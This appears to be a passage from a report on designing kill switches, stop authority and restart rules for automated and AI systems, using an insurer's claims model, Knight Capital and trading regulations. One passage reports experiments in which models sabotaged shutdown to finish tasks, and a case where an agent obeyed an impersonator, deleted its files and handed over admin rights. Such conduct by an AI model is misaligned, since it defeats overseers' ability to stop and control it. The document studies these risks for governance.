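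Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A prosecutor found in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

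Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked and was breaking the rules. But the case shows how blame falls on the person nearest the accident while the people who designed the braking and cut the staffing escape attention. This is a reason to name more people. If Uber had kept a record of who removed the second operator, on what evidence and over whose objections, investigators would have had someone else to question. The insurer should name whoever approved the closures and set the target for handling time, not a reviewer who failed to notice a missing file.

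The main reply to the objection is that nobody should be accountable for something they cannot control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) divides control into authority, access to relevant information, working tools and enough time to act. If an accountable person lacks any of these, the organisation should supply it or move the accountability to someone who has it. Jarmak also recommends testing for control with the person's own login, because a demonstration from an administrator's account does little to show what that person can do.

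The insurer could run that test in an afternoon by asking the head of claims to find out how many claims closed yesterday without a reviewer, reopen one and pause the rest. If the figure exists only on an engineer's dashboard, or the pause requires a ticket that takes two days, the head of claims is accountable in name only. Jarmak's own approval queue failed a similar check. It was supposed to hold certain actions until a person approved them, but some scripts continued without approval when a component was missing. Jarmak describes the evidence for this practice as thin, with two supporting sources, neither strong.

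Even people with real control can become too cautious if they fear blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. A head of claims with the same fear might reject every proposal for automation, including ones that would pay claimants sooner. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge a decision by what its maker knew and how they handled warnings, even if it turned out badly. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a board looking for someone to dismiss may not read the record that carefully.

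### The cost of slower launches

All this takes time. Suppose the chief risk officer needs three weeks to decide on the automatic closures, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each file. Over those 15 working days, reviewers would spend about 1,000 hours on claims the software could have closed. But on days when only 250 claims were incomplete, launching immediately would have closed 150 complete files. Over three weeks, that could leave 2,250 people without payment on valid claims, and the number would keep growing until somebody noticed.

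The delay is clearly worth it in this case, but most changes are less dangerous. If nine proposals in ten are harmless, the insurer delays all ten to prevent one bad launch. Staff may also get around a slow process by describing new uses as minor fixes, which would defeat its purpose.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that good records let companies move faster, because a hospital or bank can use AI only as quickly as it can defend the resulting decisions. They say that signing for decisions does not slow surgeons and pilots down, but they offer no measurements. They also concede that careful companies will gain an advantage only if customers, insurers and investors ask about these arrangements and act on the answers.

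Reserving close scrutiny for the systems that matter most is a more dependable way to limit the cost. For models with little effect on the business, the 2026 US guidance suggests that a bank may only need to identify them and watch for signs that they are becoming important. In urgent cases, it allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

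The insurer could also start with a trial in which the software marks the claims it would close, while reviewers continue to open those claims. After a month, the chief risk officer would know how many of the marked claims had complete files, and no claimant would have lost anything. The trial would save no time, but it would give the insurer the test result that nobody produced before the real launch.

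If the trial went well, the insurer could allow the model a small number of closures and gradually increase that number. Jarmak recommends widening a system's authority for one type of action at a time, since success at one is weak evidence of success at another. Two years of good rankings would not show that the model was ready to close claims. One practitioner's article suggests giving a system more freedom once people approve about 95 percent of its proposals unchanged, but Jarmak notes that no measurement supports that figure. As with the recruiters, a high approval rate might mean that reviewers had stopped checking the proposals.

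A change also needs more checking when the insurer can't easily undo it. If engineers reorder the queue badly, they can restore the old order the next morning, and most claimants will have lost a day. Turning off the closing step would prevent further closures, but people whose claims had already closed would keep waiting for their money until somebody found and reopened their files.

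## What does a kill switch have to stop, and how is it built?

A kill switch for the insurer's claims system has to stop more than the model. The model scores claims, a separate rule closes the 400 with the lowest scores, and another program sends letters to the claimants. If an engineer turns off only the model, the rule might keep closing claims using yesterday's scores. It might also treat missing scores as zero and close an arbitrary 400 of the day's 2,000 claims.

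### Levels, owners and actions

*AI Kill Switches* offers a way to list the places where somebody could stop a system. Each possible stop has a level, an owner and an action. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the article, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and CSET colleagues, in November 2026.

The level is the part of the technology where the stop takes effect, from the chips and data centres that run a model to the software and network connections through which it acts. The owner is whoever has technical control at that level and can carry out a shutdown order. This may be a company that neither developed nor owns the AI system. The action is what the owner does, which can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block a single address or cut the links between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or all of them.

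Broader actions cause more disruption, so it makes sense to look for the narrowest one that will halt the incident. Someone has to find out where the problem comes from, who owns the relevant stop, how to reach them, and how to check that the stop worked. At the insurer, the closing rule causes the problem, an engineer can turn it off, and the check is whether any claim closes over the next hour without a reviewer having opened it. These answers are much harder to get for an agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its deployer noticing, and stopping it may take several broad actions by different organisations.

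CSET's scheme is for policymakers, and an ordinary company can't use some of its levels. An insurer that rents its model over the internet, for example, has no chips to disconnect. Cutting the electricity would be a poor option even for governments, because on-site backup power can keep data centres running. It did so in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026).

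### What a company can switch off

Most companies can still stop a system through their own software, accounts and supplier connections. The times below are rough and assume someone prepared the stop in advance.

| Action | Who can technically do it | How fast | What keeps running | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off a feature | Engineer on call | Seconds to minutes | The model and its other uses | Little, if staff can take over the work |
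| Return to an earlier model or prompt | Engineers, or the supplier if it hosts the model | Minutes to hours | The whole system, using the older version | Any improvements made since |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | IT or security staff | Minutes, or longer if open sessions stay valid | The agent, and anything it can do through other accounts | Other software that shares the account |
| Block a tool | The team that runs the tool | Minutes | The agent and its other tools | Legitimate tasks that need the tool |
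| Empty a queue of pending actions | Engineers who run the queue | Minutes, or hours to sort good items from bad | Whatever fills the queue | Legitimate actions waiting in it |
| Cut the supplier connection | Whoever manages the supplier's access key or the network | Minutes | Rules that use stored outputs, and the supplier's model for other customers | Every product that uses the connection |

Turning off a feature is usually the best place to start because it breaks the least. This requires a feature flag, a setting that the software checks each time it runs. If the closing step has its own flag, the engineer on call can switch that step off without writing or releasing code. Unleash, a company that promotes this approach, cites two large outages in 2025, neither of which involved AI. Google Cloud failed worldwide after a routine change that had no flag. Cloudflare was down for five hours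 after a configuration update, and then committed to adding more kill switches.

*AI Kill Switch* (2026), a guide on a site of risk templates, recommends making the switch a single action rather than a 15-step procedure. It also suggests having a stopped model return a prepared response instead of an error. At the insurer, that response should be "send to a reviewer", because the closing rule could handle a blank incorrectly.

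Returning to an earlier model helps if last week's update made the rankings worse, but it would not help with the automatic closures, which come from the rule rather than the model. Iyer adds that it may not restore the old behaviour if an outside supplier owns the model.

Agents are harder to stop because they act through accounts and tools. Suppose an agent that answers emails about late deliveries starts granting refunds. Blocking the refund tool stops the payments, but the agent can still send emails promising them. Revoking its credentials stops both. But if the agent shares a service account with the parcel tracking page, this could also take down the page. Giving each agent its own account avoids this.

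Revoking an agent's access works only if the systems it writes to check whether access has been revoked. Jarmak describes a case in which a job passes from one automated worker, A, to another, B. Worker A is still running and has not been notified of the change, so it carries on. Only a check at the database stops its next write, by comparing the authority attached to the write with the current authority and rejecting the write if they differ. A company that only tells an agent to stop has no such check.

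Actions an agent has already scheduled need a separate stop. An agent might write 300 replies during the day for the mail server to send at 8 a.m. the next morning, and switching off the agent at 6 p.m. would not stop them from going out. Holding the queue is better than deleting it, because many of the replies may be fine and the rest are evidence of what went wrong.

Cutting the supplier connection is quick, but one access key often serves several products, so the insurer might lose its translation tool along with the claims model. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, which covers a bill in the US Congress, advises technology chiefs negotiating with AI vendors to consider powers to intervene. The insurer could ask for a separate key for each product and a phone number that somebody answers at night.

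Some products choose and apply a stop automatically. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes circuit breakers, which halt an agent when it passes a limit on spending or requests, and control towers, which trace what agents do and revoke their permissions when they violate a policy. In *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, Anthony (2026) reports that ServiceNow, which sells a control tower, favours a graduated response that depends on an agent's permissions and the business process it supports. For example, a company might switch off an agent that drafts meeting notes at the first sign of a problem, but remove only the riskiest tool from an agent that orders hospital supplies.

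An automatic stop is less reliable if it uses the same kind of model as the agent it monitors. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that models with shared training tend to miss the same faults, so people should keep last-resort authority to halt the system. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis about systems in which models write, defend and test software, and measurements on pairs of models are consistent with it. A limit of 20 closures an hour avoids the problem because counting needs no model. The switch should also be out of the agent's reach. Jarmak argues similarly for keeping recovery tools separate, citing a database incident in which one failure could reach both the live and recovery data.

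### Repairing what the system has already done

By the time someone turns off the closing step, other people will have acted on the closures. The finance department may have released money it had set aside, a garage may have stopped work on a car, and some claimants may have missed the deadline for complaining. Iyer advises managers to plan for "asymmetric rollback", including cases where one team withdraws its outputs after another has already used them. The two teams then have to reconcile their records.

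The insurer would start the repair by listing every claim that closed without a reviewer, which it can do only if its log records what closed each claim. Reviewers would reopen those claims, starting with the people whom delay hurts most. The insurer would then pay the valid claims, extend the missed deadlines, and correct what it had told the finance department and the garage.

Half-finished actions are harder to sort out. If a system stops just after it sends a payment but before it records having done so, nobody can tell from its records whether the money went out. Resending the payment could pay the claimant twice, and doing nothing could leave them unpaid. The usual remedy, which Jarmak also describes, is to give each payment a unique number and reuse that number for any second attempt. The bank's software can then detect the repeat and return the original result. If it can't, a person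 has to compare the system's records with the bank's.

Some harm can't be undone. If an insurer wrongly stops paying for a patient's nursing home, a later refund doesn't make up for the weeks of care the patient missed.

### The fallback

While a system is off, something else has to do its work. McEachran (2026) argues in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that organisations need a plan for an AI shutdown because it can disrupt daily operations. The insurer could have reviewers read every claim, as they used to, but 400 extra claims a day at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours, which is full-time work for nine people. If the insurer cut those jobs after the launch, it no longer has the staff to do this, and the head of claims will be reluctant to use the switch.

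A cheaper fallback can do part of the model's work. Reviewers might read urgent claims first and write to the other claimants about the delay. The insurer would need to choose this plan before an emergency and keep enough reviewers practiced at reading claims.

Abrupt stops can cause harm even with a fallback in place. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases may leave some in neither. A trading firm that switches off its software still holds shares whose price keeps changing. Restarting is risky too, because the system must handle the backlog along with the day's new work. Software that automatically retries failed requests adds to the load when the system has the least capacity to spare. Jarmak recommends limiting how much work the system accepts until it has caught up.

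### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital shows what can happen when a company has no plan for stopping a fast automated system. Its SMARS program, conventional software that did not use AI, split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

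The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new trading programme on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for it. That code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight also reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, intending it to switch on the new code instead.

Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop sending orders when it had filled the customer's request. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

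In the last days of July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg instead of the new code.

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

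When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, orders carrying the reused flag set off Power Peg, which kept sending new orders because it received no signal that it had finished. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

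Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. But the limit did not block any orders, and the monitoring screen showed neither the limit nor an alert. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large positions were coming from.

Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and left its technology team to look for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so they began to fail in the same way as the eighth. Going back to the earlier version was dangerous because the meaning of the flag had changed since that version was in use.

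Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the losses from growing without anyone having to find the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight had loss limits that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies, but it had no automatic shutdown for SMARS.

### What trading rules require

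Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which covers brokers with direct access to US markets. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these brokers to have controls that reject orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The text of the rule does not mention a kill switch.

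The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", though it may assign certain regulatory checks to another broker by contract. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed such a certificate five months before the failure, but it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. Knight had never considered in its reviews that SMARS might malfunction.

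In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, still faults some firms for relying on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work, or for letting an exchange set their limits. It recommends regularly testing whether automatic blocks trigger when an order crosses a limit.

EU law uses the term "kill functionality". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all exchanges. They must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that they can cancel some orders without cancelling all of them. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to contact someone who does.

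Cancelling open orders would not have been enough at Knight, because SMARS would have sent more. The regulation also requires a trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The insurer's limit of 20 closures an hour could work the same way. Under the regulation, monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds of unexpected activity, and firms must periodically test whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

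The regulation also requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, to have another way to manage the orders and positions that remain after the shutdown, and to test these arrangements every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires an exchange to be able to delete a firm's orders at the firm's request if the firm is technically unable to delete them itself.

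Such rules do not guarantee that a firm can stop its software. Knight had been subject to the US rule for about a year when SMARS failed. Trading is also an easier case than most uses of AI, because software can detect an order that is too large more easily than a claim it should not have closed.

### A shutdown drill

A drill shows whether the people who are supposed to stop a system can do it with the access they really have. The insurer should first decide what counts as success, for example that no claim closes unread more than ten minutes after someone reports a problem. It could then add 20 dummy claims with complete files, set up so that they receive low scores, and proceed as follows:

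1. In the evening, a reviewer reports a wrongly closed dummy claim, using only the contact details in the staff instructions.
2. The engineer on call turns off the closing step from their own account, without help from an administrator.
3. A colleague watches the claims database, not the switch's own display, and notes when the last dummy claim closes.
4. The next day, reviewers handle all 2,000 claims, and the head of claims records how many are left at closing time.
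5. The head of claims tries to restart the closing step without the model reviewer's agreement, which the software should refuse.

The drill could fail at any of these points. The phone number may belong to someone who left in March, the engineer's account may be able to see the flag but not change it, or the closing step may keep working through the list of 400 claims it loaded that morning. The insurer would want to find these problems before an emergency. It should rehearse first on a copy of the system, in case the drill closes real claims.

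Later drills can be less predictable. The insurer could hold one while the head of claims is on holiday, or stop the system between sending a payment and recording it. Repeating the drill after a change of staff, accounts or software is as important as holding it every year, because any of these changes can break a switch that used to work.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, suggests shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. That is long enough to test the switch but not a fallback, because almost any office can cope without its software for five minutes. The insurer would need most of a day without its software to discover that it was nine reviewers short.

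### Is there really a button?

Critics say the term "kill switch" wrongly implies that a single button exists. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, published in September 2026, that a factory may have one big switch, but for AI that is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects to the metaphor itself because it reduces many connected technologies to one switch.

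They are right about the technology, as the table of stops shows, but a company can still make one decision trigger several stops. Trading firms asked about this when the EU rules were new. *Kill functionality* (2017), the answer from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, said that firms did not need a single button connected to all their systems. They could combine switches with procedures, as long as a single decision could get all their orders, or any subset of them, withdrawn immediately.

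The insurer could meet the same standard with one phone call. The on-call engineer would turn off the closing step, IT staff would suspend its account, and the mail team would hold the letters. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

The name "kill switch" can still mislead a board that doesn't ask what the switch stops. A plain label would help, such as "This switch stops automatic closures. It does not stop scoring or letters already in the queue, and it does not reopen claims."

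## Who should be allowed to stop a system, and on what evidence?

The insurer's label describes what the switch stops. Staff still need to know which of them may use it, and how sure they have to be. Perez divides the problem into four elements:

- technical affordances: what people can interrupt, how quickly, and with what side effects
- interruption authority: who may stop what, on what conditions, and over whose objection
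- epistemic triggers: what evidence is enough to justify a stop
- epistemic standing: whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop

The insurer has the technical means to stop the closures, but nobody has decided whether, say, three wrongly closed files are enough evidence to do so. Standing, the right to call for a stop, is the easiest element to overlook. Claimants may have been phoning all week to say they sent every document. Their calls are evidence of the same fault, but the insurer may be filing them as ordinary complaints.

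### From escalators to agents

The four elements look very different from one technology to another. Perez compares four settings:

| Setting | What a stop involves | Who may stop it | What evidence justifies it | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | A button halts it at once, usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard that people can see | Anyone's |
| Process plant, such as a refinery | A staged shutdown | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds set in advance | Certified experts and officials |
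| Railway | Alarms, brakes and signals that have to work together | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Rules written for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
| Agentic AI | Several partial stops, which the agent may work around | Developer, deployer and infrastructure companies, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement, using evidence the agent may be able to alter | Split among developer, deployer and users |

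A refinery needs trained operators because an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process controls. Stopping a simpler machine can also be dangerous. In July 2013, firefighters put out a fire on a locomotive parked above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and shut it down as railway instructions directed. No other locomotive was running to supply the air brakes, and the crew had set too few hand brakes to hold the train alone. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died.

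If a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on a modern train, the driver decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform. This is sensible because stopping one train affects the trains behind it, but passengers may not know that the driver has this choice. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoky carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response, and climbed out onto the track.

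An agent is different because it can resist being stopped. In experiments, some models have sabotaged a shutdown to finish a task, although Perez cautions that the tests were artificial. Agents can also obey too readily. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges.

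The insurer's closing step is most like an escalator, because turning it off is quick and fairly safe as long as reviewers are available. But a passer-by can see a person caught in an escalator, while someone has to open a closed file to see that it was complete.

### Anyone may stop it

Giving everyone the power to stop a machine removes the delay of finding the right person, but it does not ensure that someone will act. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), about 12 people walked past before someone called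 the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later.

Any rider had the authority to stop the escalator, but nobody was responsible for doing it. Some may not have noticed the button or known that they were allowed to use it. Afterwards the transit authority ran a campaign about the buttons, and the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), a fire department notice, advised riders to look for them before stepping on. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and a fellow rider pressed the button after about two minutes, according to Perez. One rescue is weak evidence that the campaign worked, since news coverage of the death may have taught people just as much.

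Staff on duty can act even faster. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *2026.06.05 Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes a station manager who shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after someone fell.

Workplaces can train everyone who has the power to stop a system. On a Toyota production line, any worker who sees a fault can pull the andon cord, and Rosenbacke and colleagues emphasise that nobody may punish them for it. A pull usually calls a team leader first, and the line stops only if the two of them have not solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that workstation. Because a needless pull causes little disruption, the worker needs very little evidence to pull the cord.

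US offshore oil and gas rules use a similar design. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) introduced "stop work authority", which lets anyone on an installation halt work that poses an imminent danger. Under the resulting section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), people who are told to stop must do so immediately. Companies must explain the procedure to new staff and review it at safety meetings, which should make workers less likely to hesitate.

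### One officer, several functions or a committee

California's refinery rules let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. This suits a plant where a badly executed shutdown is itself dangerous. However, it leaves the decision to one person, who may be absent or may have reasons to keep the unit running.

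Airline pilots show how strong those reasons can be. A pilot whose approach is unstable, for example too fast or too high, is supposed to abandon the landing. Perez cites a finding that only about 3 percent of unstable approaches are abandoned. The pilots have the authority, the training and a rule to follow, but the runway is in front of them and most such landings turn out fine. A head of claims who has promised the board faster payments is in a similar position.

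Another design gives each of several functions a veto. Before a rocket launch, the launch director asks each station whether it is "go" or "no-go", and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the person who objects does not have to win an argument. But the poll may not include everyone who has an objection. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the officials who made the final launch decision never heard the objection.

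A committee can weigh more evidence than any one officer, and its members can share the blame for an unpopular decision. But it has to meet before it can act, and that delay is a serious drawback when claims are closing at eight in the evening. If it decides by majority, a member who has seen the fault must also persuade others who have not.

A calculation shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose five people judge independently, each with a 60 percent chance of recognising a real fault and a 5 percent chance of objecting when nothing is wrong.

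| Rule | Chance of stopping when the fault is real | Chance of stopping when there is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 60% | 5% |
| Any one of five can stop it | 99% | 23% |
| Three of five must agree | 68% | 0.1% |

The "any one" rule catches nearly every fault but produces many more false alarms. The majority rule almost eliminates false alarms but misses about a third of real faults. In practice the gain from adding people would be smaller, because five people looking at the same dashboard tend to miss the same things. The insurer would do better with a reviewer, an engineer and someone who handles complaints than with five engineers.

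An organization can also combine these designs by letting many people order a short stop and fewer people order a long one. Under the insurer's table of powers, either the head of claims or the engineer on call can pause the closing step. The insurer could also let any reviewer have it turned off until noon the next day, with no more than a one-line reason. The head of claims or the model reviewer could then extend the pause, and a committee could review any pause that lasts more than a week. For an agent, the insurer would also need a way to check who is giving the order, such as a login that the agent does not control.

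### How sure do they have to be?

Suppose the reviewer suspects that the number of incomplete claims has fallen to about 280 a day. The software still closes 400, so if the reviewer is right, it is closing 120 complete files. If each wrongful closure does $1,500 of harm, including the delayed payment, whatever the claimant has to borrow or go without, and the work of correcting the mistake, the daily harm is $180,000. If the insurer turns off the closing step, staff must review 400 claims by hand at $20 each, which costs $8,000 a day.

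Call the chance that the fault is real *p*, the daily harm if it is real *H*, and the daily cost of the fallback *C*. Leaving the step on costs *p* × *H* a day on average. Turning it off costs *C* whether or not the fault is real. The insurer should therefore stop when

*p* × *H* > *C*

or, dividing both sides by *H*, when *p* is greater than $8,000 ÷ $180,000, which is about 4 percent. The reviewer does not need to be certain, or even to think the fault is likely. The insurer would break even if only one in 22 such stops proved justified.

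Product staff might do the same calculation with the cost in their own budget, $100 to handle each complaint. For them *H* is $12,000, and the threshold is $8,000 ÷ $12,000, or about 67 percent. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 30 percent chance of a fault. The reviewer wants to stop immediately, and product staff want to wait for better evidence. Each may think the other is being unreasonable about the evidence, when they actually disagree about whose losses to count. Further investigation will settle the argument only if it moves the estimate below 4 percent or above 67 percent.

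The insurer should agree on *H* before launch, when nobody is defending a feature or a decision. *H* should include what claimants lose, and someone outside the product team should approve it.

The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that the stop works at once and that reviewers are available and make no mistakes.
- It treats closures as harmless when the suspected fault is absent, although some would still be wrong.
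- It gives every wrongful closure the same price. A claimant who goes without a car for a week and one who misses medical treatment suffer very different losses, and money may not repair the second.
- It ignores the cost of stopping and restarting. If that came to $10,000 in overtime and confusion, the threshold for a one-day stop would rise to 10 percent.

Some stops also cause harm that continues after the stop ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Where the fallback endangers people, as it might in a hospital that relies on software to prioritise emergency patients, *C* could be so large that staff should want strong evidence before switching the software off.

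A quick check can be more useful than a long debate about *p*. A reviewer could open ten randomly chosen closed files in under two hours. If the fault is real, 30 percent of closures are wrong, so the chance that all ten files are incomplete, and were therefore closed correctly, is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. If a reviewer who began with a 10 percent suspicion finds that all ten were closed correctly, the suspicion should fall to about 0.3 percent, well below the threshold, assuming no wrongful closures occur without the fault. The closing step can stay off during the check, since a two-hour pause does very little harm.

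### Triggers written in advance

Staff are unlikely to do this arithmetic well during an emergency, so it makes sense to turn the result into a trigger beforehand. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which were written "when everyone was calm", as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it. US exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. They halt it again at 13 percent and close for the day at 20 percent. New York introduced its first version in 1988, after the October 1987 crash.

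A fixed threshold can be badly chosen. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. It was triggered on two of its first four days, and many investors blamed it for encouraging people to sell before the market shut. The regulator then suspended it. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through.

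The insurer could have a reviewer open 20 randomly chosen closures each day and turn off the closing step if two or more were wrong. If 30 percent of closures were wrong, this check would catch the fault on about 99 days in 100. If 2 percent were wrong on a normal day, the check would cause a false alarm about once every 17 days. Raising the trigger to three wrong closures would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect smaller faults.

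The trigger should also cover missing information. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, drivers who ran over a warning detonator had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The insurer could likewise set the closing step to turn off automatically if nobody has recorded the day's sample by noon.

An alarm is of little use if people explain it away. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators mistakenly attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar drainage problem, and the release of a toxic chemical killed four workers. When the insurer's trigger is met, staff should therefore turn off the closing step before they look for an explanation.

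When a problem grows slowly, a single day's sample may never look bad enough to stop the system. If wrongful closures rise from 2 percent to 5 percent over six months, each week will resemble the last. The insurer could compare every month with the first month after launch rather than the previous month. Perez describes this kind of drift as a distinct way for stops to fail, since no single step justifies a stop.

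Under the AI Act's duty to suspend, the deployer decides for itself whether it has reason to think that a system presents a risk. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, and adds that the deployer has no independent way to find risks that remain when it follows the provider's instructions. He also criticises AI rules for disregarding what bystanders know. A company can correct some of this by counting outsiders' reports. If the insurer receives five complaints in a day about documents that claimants say they sent, it might treat them as equivalent to a bad sample, and tell each person who complained what it did. The passengers at Holland Park might have stayed in their carriage if someone had told them that the driver had received the alarm.

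### Why restarting should be harder

A needless stop costs the insurer $8,000 a day, and the insurer can end it the next morning. A mistaken restart could bring back $180,000 a day in harm, and after a justified stop everyone knows the fault is possible. Restarting is also less urgent than stopping, which may have to be decided within minutes. By the time anyone considers a restart, a fallback is usually running and they can wait for a test.

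Offshore rules let everyone stop work, but only the person with "ultimate work authority" on the installation may restart it. OSHAcademy, a safety training provider, stresses that this person must first find that the imminent danger does not exist or is over. The decision must be recorded in writing as soon as practicable.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the same asymmetry in the evidence. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, a day after its second fatal crash. European regulators followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March, before anyone had established the cause. The US ban ended 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the software and regulators had reviewed the changes and the pilot training. Each aircraft still needed the required corrections before it could fly. The order had set no return date, and lifting it did not depend on completing the accident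 investigation. Perez argues that AI governance has no counterpart to this sequence.

Before the insurer turns automatic closures back on, it should require:

- an explanation of what went wrong, or a limit that makes a repeat harmless even without one
- a test on the files that the software closed wrongly, and on a fresh sample
- agreement from the model reviewer, as its table of powers already says
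- a plan for people whose claims are still wrongly closed
- a trial at lower volume, perhaps 20 closures a day for the first week
- a written record of who approved the restart and on what evidence

The second test matters because engineers can fix the known examples without fixing the cause. In this case, the better remedy would be to stop closing a fixed number of claims.

Requiring proof before a restart can keep a harmless system off indefinitely, especially if the people who must approve the restart gain nothing from it. Circuit breakers avoid this by reopening the market on a timer. That works because the halt is meant to give traders time to think, and there is nothing to repair. Perez wants emergency orders from public authorities to expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are needed. He also wants each order to state its reasons, the conditions for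 resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal.

The insurer can use parts of both approaches. A reviewer's pause can expire at noon because it needed so little evidence. Once the daily sample has confirmed a fault, the closing step should stay off until someone shows that the problem is fixed. The head of claims should be able to ask the chief risk officer for a decision within, say, two days.

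### False alarms and retaliation

If people stop a system whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 4 percent, many stops will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who criticises every false alarm in effect raises that threshold. A reviewer who expects to be criticised for a mistaken stop may wait until they are 90 percent sure there is a fault, even though the written threshold is 4 percent.

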